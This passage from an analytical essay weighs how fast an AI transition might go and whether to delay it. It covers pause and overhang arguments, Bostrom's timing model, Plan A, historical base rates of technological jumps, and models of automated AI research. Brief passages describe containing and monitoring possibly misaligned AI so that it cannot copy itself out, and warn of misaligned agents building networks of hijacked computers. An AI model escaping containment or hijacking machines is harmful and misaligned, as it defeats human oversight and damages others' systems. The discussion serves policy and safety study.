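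The argument about coordination was that in 2023 there were only a handful of leading AI companies, all of them Western and most openly concerned about AI risk. Waiting might bring more competitors, including Chinese ones, and make agreement harder.

Even if this is right, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that an early start is worthwhile only if time during takeoff is more valuable than time beforehand. One reader guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by three months. Another thought time during takeoff was about ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. Together, these guesses imply that the pause would gain six ordinary months and lose the equivalent of thirty. Much of that loss would disappear if governments also stopped the stock of chips from growing during the pause.

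A basic objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies can hurry, but technology largely determines what happens next. A reader sympathetic to hurrying imagined two equally likely worlds. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises it from 5 to 50 per cent. The average chance of survival is 25 per cent with hurrying and 3 per cent without, but nearly all of the difference comes from the increase from 5 to 50, for which the reader offered no evidence.

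The overhang argument also assumes that no one can control the supply of chips. Another reader replied that chip manufacture might be easier to restrain than software because it depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. If the reason to start early is that chips are scarce, building more of them weakens the case for starting early. A critique from early 2024 made this point in its title, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*.

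By September 2026 Altman was saying that AI companies needed to "pace the frontier". He and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability, so this was less of a reversal than it sounds. The early start was supposed to make such an agreement easier, and it may have done so among the companies. It is less certain that takeoff has been slow, as promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited a drastic acceleration of progress since roughly the summer as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. Epoch AI's index shows no such acceleration, though it would miss one that had so far affected only unreleased systems.

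### How long a delay is worth

Delay does harm even when it makes AI safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He counts only the interests of people already alive.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it now with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

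(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching, whereas a real government could wait for safety research. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If *k* is constant, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

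(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

The formula balances the risk that a little more safety work would remove against the deaths that would occur in the meantime.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | About 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | About 4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | Under 2 years |

Bostrom also finds that very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon shrinks, and that very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. Intermediate rates justify the longest delays, typically a few years unless the initial risk is very high. The best delay is longer if people value distant years less, and shorter if they expect a better quality of life after launch. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which partly resembles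 OpenAI's idea of saving time for the later stage. He adds that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is probably about whose interests count. Bostrom acknowledges that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be justified when they reduce the risk of extinction. His model also leaves out most of what preservation covers. A world in which people lived for 1,400 years with no say in how they were governed would count as a complete success unless an analyst lowered the model's value for quality of life to account for this.

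In the table, the risk falls at a steady rate as the years pass. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI, and so rejects the picture of it as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the value of *k* depends partly on what people choose to do. Four years spent testing safeguards could reduce the risk by a very different amount than four years spent waiting.

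### A decade or a year or two

Plan A aims for about ten years between the American-Chinese agreement and superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons for not choosing fifty. The agreement could collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Either country might also train a secret military AI on the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors fail to find, though the AI Futures Project estimates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a small laboratory could train a dangerous system. Scott Alexander's own additional reason is that war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent would continue during a long delay.

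The plan therefore raises capability during the slowdown, so that AI systems can do alignment research. Its safety case relies on containment and monitoring, and does not assume that these systems share human aims. They stay in guarded data centres, where outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and refer anything suspicious to people. This approach would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan pauses before reaching one.

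Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks for a shorter delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time for alignment. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

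Amodei's staff had described the danger in stronger terms. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that days before the essay appeared, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Elon Musk also backed the call for pacing, but Outlook India reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay their release without slowing development. If laboratories kept advancing while everyone else used older models, the public would have less experience of powerful AI, and an eventual release would be more abrupt. Withholding a model that criminals would misuse could still be sensible, but it would not give alignment researchers more time before the next model.

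### Rivals, inspectors and whoever sets the limit

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the most common criticisms of the plan, beginning with the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it. The response to Amodei's proposal gave the critics some support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Later in September, Reuters reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is far short of a shared limit.

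The AI Futures Project replies that an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing the race. Inspections would also mean that neither side had to trust the other. Amodei would protect America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The two approaches conflict, because stronger restrictions make a later offer to cooperate look more like a way of keeping China behind.

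Enforcement is hardest where AI progress depends more on knowledge than on chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A creates an overhang because it holds back algorithmic progress but lets computing power grow, so a breakthrough would have a large stock of chips to run on. The reader wanted legal limits on sharing AI research. Kokotajlo answered that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant said that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run it.

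Another suggestion was to let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips. Its proposer thought this alone might gain fifteen to thirty years in many scenarios. It would reduce the overhang but leave fewer chips for beneficial uses. Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed halt would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective later. They also accept that the political will does not yet exist.

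Any body that can set a worldwide limit on AI is itself powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies to contain a superintelligence can worsen the ordinary risks of AI by concentrating control of the technology. Officials might use the limit to favour certain companies, or keep it in place after the danger had passed. Axios says Plan A would instead spread power across more companies and countries. The approved systems would be available worldwide, and the two governments would have to act together to raise the limit, though other countries would still have little say.

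Plan A also partly answers the objection about lost benefits, since it expects cures and rapid growth in the 2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. If that optimism about AI is mistaken, however, the world would live under inspections and restrictions with much less danger to justify them. Alexander says nothing in the plan would matter much in that case, but he concludes this too quickly, because controls on chips and research could outlast the reason for them.

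### When added time helps

Added time improves preservation if methods for controlling AI improve faster than its capabilities during that time. For that, researchers need useful work they can do on the systems they are allowed to have, and someone needs the authority to stop a project when that work reveals a problem. The slowdown has to cover systems inside laboratories as well as public releases. Rivals have to slow down too, or be far enough behind that their progress does not force the leaders to resume. Idle chips and unused algorithms must not build up, unless developers will later use them in small, tested steps. Voters or other governments must also be able to remove the people who control the slowdown. Otherwise, the slowdown may protect lives but concentrate power and make mistakes harder to correct.

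The six parts of preservation also need time at different stages. Alignment research benefits mainly from time with powerful systems that people can still contain, while courts, schools and labour markets need time after AI begins to change them. Plan A provides much more time for alignment research than for these institutions to adapt. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, several years before superintelligence.

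## Estimating likelihood from historical cases

The five running cases differ greatly in what they would preserve, but an analyst also has to estimate how likely each one is. There has been no earlier transition to advanced AI to count, so analysts usually use a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one in some respect. The *base rate* of an event is how often it happened in those cases, per case or per year.

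The analyst chooses several classes of historical cases, finds the rate of past events in each, and checks whether the causes of those events are also present in AI. This check is needed before applying the past rates to AI.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts counted sudden jumps in past technological progress to estimate how often they occur. Its researchers collected inventions that looked likely to have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They then picked measures for which they could find data, such as the longest bridge span. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, and 20 contained at least one jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

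The "large and robust" category matters most for AI. A jump in this category equals at least a century of earlier progress and, in the researchers' judgement, clearly breaks with a well-formed trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that qualified.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
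| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
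| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some famous inventions are missing from the list of sudden jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. The study's two AI trends were also smooth. AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition program from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead stands out on the graph.

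On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. If that rate is constant, the chance of at least one in a decade is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

This figure is the chance of a jump in one measure that the analyst names in advance. Someone who watches fifty independent measures, each with a 1 per cent chance, has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one jump. The single-measure figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because one could happen through fast but continuous progress.

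A century of progress is a very high threshold for a large jump in a fast-moving field. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a model would have to score about 1,500 points above the trend to qualify. The best score so far is 167. The study would not list a five-year jump, although one would shock any government.

In the same data, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend. An estimate of the chance that AI will cross a particular level, such as human level, in a jump should therefore start nearer 14 per cent than 1 per cent.

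Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids some of this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Twelve of them (24 per cent) seemed to have had a big jump at some point. The essay guesses that a third of these would count as large and robust, which makes 8 per cent. It raises this to about 30 per cent for the chance that AI is a technology that has such a jump, an adjustment it describes as not principled. If AI is, the essay puts the chance of the jump at 2 per cent a year. Together, these estimates give a roughly 5 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in AI over ten years.

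A reader who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied that some entries on the list, such as robotics, are so broad that a jump somewhere within them is almost certain. Another reader thought the distinction between gradual and sudden progress unhelpful, since progress that looks continuous to a few specialists can hit everyone else without warning. Ships grew gradually in Europe, for example, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

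### Which causes carry over

Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the ocean therefore jumped, even though speed and range had both improved step by step.

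AI research could have a threshold like this if AI systems can do almost everything a researcher does but people still have to do the rest. Brain emulation is an even clearer candidate. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that models the risks of AI, points out that getting 99 per cent of the way to an emulation presumably gives far less than 99 per cent of its abilities.

Other causes of sudden jumps apply less well to AI. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy. Grace found that jumps were more common in secondary features, such as size, than in measures close to a product's purpose. AI companies compete directly on how capable their systems are, so progress on their main measures should be smoother than it was for the altitude of artillery shells.

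Sudden spending helped produce the atomic bomb, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one participant calculated how far ahead of the trend a similar surge in spending could have put a secret American AI project. The project would have cost about a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the leading projects of the time. At the rate AI computing was then growing, this would have put it slightly less than four years ahead. Leading projects now cost far more, which leaves less room for such a leap in spending.

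Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress instead of a return to the old rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

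Hanson's reference class is changes in the growth of the whole economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modeled two million years of estimated world output as a few periods of exponential growth. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* gives rounded figures.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
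| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

He projects the next mode's doubling time by assuming a similar speed-up. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. The article states a range of a week to a month, which is shorter than its figures imply. The 1998 paper estimated 1.3 to 2.3 weeks because its preferred model put the eventual doubling time of industry at 6.3 years.

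Hanson expects the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, if the change is as gradual as the industrial revolution after allowing for the faster pace. He thinks machines that can do most human mental work could cause such a change. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a substitute for labour would affect the whole economy, whereas even a spectacular improvement in mining or transport affects only a small part of it.

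He estimates the date of the next transition by counting doublings in each growth mode. Output doubled nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and had doubled ten times under industry when he wrote the article, so by this count a new mode is overdue. Brain size, which he treats as an earlier mode, doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, and a comparison with that mode puts the next transition at around 2075.

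These counts can also give a rough probability of another transition. Two transitions in 26 doublings is one per 13 doublings, or about 5 per cent per decade at 15 years per doubling. Counting years instead, two transitions in two million years gives a probability of one in 100,000 per decade, which is about 5,000 times lower. Counting doublings makes more sense if larger economies have more chances to discover a new way of growing, which is one of the explanations Hanson considers.

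Two past transitions provide very little evidence. Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the last two, the chance that it falls between them is only one in three. The estimate also depends on the model. A sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred model, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, but it gives possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900, the four-term model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The paper's abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

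There may not have been separate modes at all. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* prompted a long argument over whether growth instead accelerated steadily. One equation covers both possibilities:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy grows, and the equation predicts infinite output at a finite date. One participant estimated B at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC. Garfinkel's regression on population before 1700 gave a range from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. He warned that the data are too poor for this result to mean much. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent, and figures for ancient populations are far less certain.

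*A note on historical economic growth* concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible on either account, but says there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern. The history is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but we can't reliably use it to predict when they will next change or by how much.

### Electricity and computing

Electricity and computers suggest a much slower transition. The economic historian Paul David compared the two in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the power station opened.

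Many early adopters of electric power replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the factory around the flow of work. These gains were delayed because the new layout often required a new building, and few owners would scrap a working factory to get one.

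Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, then slowed again about ten years later.

Neither electricity nor computing started a new growth mode. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, a period that includes most of the spread of electricity and all of the spread of computing. IEEE Spectrum similarly reports that no single technology had much effect on world output from 1950 to 2003.

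This class is the best historical support for slow diffusion, the case that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The main cause of the slowness also applies to AI, since a hospital that buys an AI system still has to change its procedures, training and liability rules. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because software spreads faster than wiring and a sufficiently capable AI could plan the reorganisation itself. The class also covers only economic effects, so the forty years that factories took to electrify is almost no evidence of how fast AI might improve inside a laboratory.

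### Human evolution

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is with human evolution, the only case in which general intelligence has appeared. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar basic design, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a modest change in brains made this possible, a modest change in an AI system might have a similar effect, perhaps within a single training run.

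Christiano replies that evolution, unlike AI developers, was not selecting for such abilities. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he adds that intelligence is enormously useful to groups of humans, but selection acts on individuals, who gain much less. A person barely benefits from passing on knowledge. He expects the narrow quantity that evolution selects for to change continuously, while other abilities can change extremely fast.

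Another explanation is that humans pulled ahead of other species mostly because of culture. A species that can accumulate knowledge, even slowly, eventually gets far ahead of one that can't. If so, this ability was a real threshold, but humans have already crossed it. An AI slightly better at accumulating knowledge than people would enter a world that already has libraries, so it wouldn't necessarily gain the same advantage.

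Christiano's reply is strong for abilities that companies measure and train for, such as programming, but weaker for abilities that nobody has thought to measure, which could still appear suddenly. We also can't estimate how common such leaps are from this case, because it is a single example and only a species that had already made the leap could ask the question.

### Counting only the years of effort

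Another approach uses almost no history except how long people have been trying to build AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. A long run of failures lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year.

The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it gives the next trial a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no trials at all this is one half, so the rule implies that the first researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson found severe problems with this calculation, as he explained in the version that Open Philanthropy published, and replaced the rule with a wider family in which the analyst chooses the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is *p*, one simple member of the family gives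 the next year a probability of

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

after *n* failures. Suppose research began in 1956 and every year from 1957 onwards counts as one trial.

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, estimated at the end of 2020 | The same, if 2026 also ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent, and other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent.

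In the last column, the estimates fall even though AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, because the rule counts those years only as six more failures. This is the method's main weakness. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, which gives recent effort more weight, but the answer then depends on which kind of effort matters. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* said that no one could identify a "first trial" or give it a sensible probability, and called the method useless.

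A prior like this is still a reasonable check on someone who claims near-certainty without much argument, but evidence about what AI systems can do should quickly outweigh it. It also estimates only when AGI will arrive, not whether the arrival will be gradual or sudden.

### Choosing classes without choosing the answer

People usually pick the historical cases that support what they already believe. Those who expect a leap cite human evolution and nuclear weapons, while those who expect slow change cite electricity. Hanson, who expects fast growth without a single dominant project, cites farming and industry, which spread across many societies. Each of these cases resembles AI in some way, so people on every side can point to a real similarity.

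People can also favor one side through their choice of measure. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive energy per weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosive effect. Nuclear weapons can therefore be cited as evidence for either a sudden or a gradual transition. People who cite the AI benchmarks of 2026 can choose their measure in the same way.

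Analysts can best guard against bias in choosing reference classes by writing down the question, the classes and the measure before looking up any rates, and by including at least one class that someone who disagrees with them would choose. They should then publish the answer from every class, because an average alone doesn't show how far apart the answers are.

An analyst estimating how likely AI is to reach human level through a sudden break with its earlier trend could use three reference classes: the technologies in the AI Impacts study, the two AI trends within that study, and the evolution of human intelligence, which Yudkowsky's side would choose.

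| Class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trends | 14% of progress came in large, robust jumps | 14% |
| Earlier AI trends | No jumps in two trends | 25% |
| Human evolution | One jump in one case | 67% |

The raw rates for the last two classes are 0 and 100 per cent, which are not credible with only one or two cases, so the table uses Laplace's rule to pull them towards the middle. The smooth record of AI gives a higher estimate than technology in general because two trends are too few to justify a low one. The classes are not independent, and they define a jump differently. Human evolution, for instance, has no well-formed trend against which to measure a century of progress.

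An analyst who thinks AI is mostly like other technologies might give the classes weights of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, for an average of about 21 per cent. One who thinks it is mostly like evolution might choose 20, 10 and 70, for an average of 52 per cent. Both should report the full range from 14 to 67 per cent alongside their own figure. They now disagree almost entirely about how much weight evolution deserves, which depends on whether AI developers deliberately train for the abilities that matter most.

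## Estimating likelihood from models of AI-driven research

Historical base rates leave out almost everything now happening inside AI companies. Another way to estimate the likelihood of an intelligence explosion is to model the feedback loop that would drive it and measure the loop's strength. Most of these models share a core that comes from economists' work on how ordinary research drives growth.

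### The central model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, developers get the same performance from half the computing power. Let *R* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that researchers have done so far. The model assumes that

*A* = *R*ʳ

The exponent *r* is the return to research. Each doubling of cumulative effort doubles the software *r* times, so software quadruples if *r* is 2 and improves by only about 41 per cent if *r* is 0.5.

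Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so the effort it adds each month is proportional to *A*. Together the two assumptions give

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

Better software provides more researchers, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for this, and growth speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if it is below 1, growth slows, although the software keeps improving.

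In this model each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. At *r* = 1.5 the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months, so all four take about 17.5 months. At *r* = 0.7 the next three take 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months, so all four take about 40 months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for four doublings | Time until progress is ten times faster |
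|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 40 months | Never |
| 1.0 | Same length | 24 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 20 months | 50 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17.5 months | 26 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 16 months | 19 months |

It is hard to estimate *r* from the early doublings. The first four take less than five months longer when *r* is 1.2 than when it is 1.9, but the tenfold speed-up comes two and a half years later. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. AI research can pass the threshold of 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid below the threshold for other reasons, such as companies spending more.

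An *r* above 1 also need not produce dramatic progress in the first year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses figures which imply that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. At *r* = 1.5, four doublings would take 17.5 months and add 18 points, a slower rise than the index has recently shown from better software and more chips combined. The model holds the number of chips fixed, so a company that kept buying them would progress faster.

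The formula fails over longer periods. At *r* = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 29 months. Real software can't become infinitely good, so *r* must fall below 1 at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of growth to slow into an S-curve well before the formula reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

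### Estimates of *r*

The most detailed recent discussion comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. They use a slightly more general equation:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the research effort at a given moment, λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at once, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. When λ is 1, this is the model above.

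When λ is not 1, *r* still determines whether growth speeds up, but the pace depends on λ − β. The paper averages estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. With these values and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. With the same *r*, reaching that speed would take 23 months if λ were 1 and 32 months if λ were 0.7.

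The high value of λ is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The value may be high because the supply of chips was also growing during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress due to chips is attributed to researchers.

The three central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields.

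Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value of *r* could be lower or higher. Some inventions, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help large models far more than small ones, so they would have helped less without the growth in computing power. That suggests a lower *r* when chips are fixed. But *r* could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Most estimates also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers of the same quality, though many mediocre researchers may be unable to do the work of one genius.

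Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research more simply, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They take efficiency and inputs to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1, the threshold value. Other published estimates of software progress at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would give returns of 0.8 to 2.1 with the same input growth. The evidence favours a return above 1 under the conditions of the past decade, but it doesn't establish what would happen if only the number of automated researchers grew.

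### Chips for experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) each day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that could take a person up to a day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

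Those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If millions of new researchers had to share the same chips, many might spend their time waiting for results.

Suppose *r* was 1.5 when chips and researchers grew together. If doubling the researchers without adding chips increases useful research by only 50%, the strength of the loop falls to 1.5 × log₂(1.5), or about 0.88, and growth fades even though *r* was well above 1.

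In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

The likelihood of a sudden transition depends heavily on how large AI experiments have to be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that better algorithms have always reduced the compute that experiments need, so automated researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips. But if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, a company that can run a hundred a year would use its better algorithms to make each one bigger, and would still run a hundred. Chan and colleagues think the limited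 data rule out an explosion from software alone in that case. They add that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and that nobody outside the companies has the data to tell how far such extrapolation works.

### Tasks AI can't do

Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of research work and does it twenty times faster, while people still do the other 10 per cent at the old speed. The whole process then takes 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 14.5 per cent of the original time, so research is about seven times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it ten times faster. The tasks left to people therefore limit the speed of research much more than their share of the work suggests.

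Something similar can happen to the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If the two initially cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. They also note that some parts of a system are already near their limits. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

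These tasks need not stop an explosion if AI keeps taking them over. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result provided automation advances quickly enough. Their argument is theoretical, however, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

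A shortage of training data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and coding, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and test whether the change helped. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

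### Training time and physical tests

Some steps in AI research take time however clever the researchers are. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and a model can't help design its successor until it has been trained. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each cycle of AI improving AI takes the generation time. He shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

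Suppose each generation takes three months and the improvements are 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold. After a year the system is 1,024 times better. This growth is faster than exponential, but the next generation still takes three months and brings a finite gain. Ord's result therefore removes the mathematical singularity but doesn't rule out a very fast transition. Developers can also shorten the generation time by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one.

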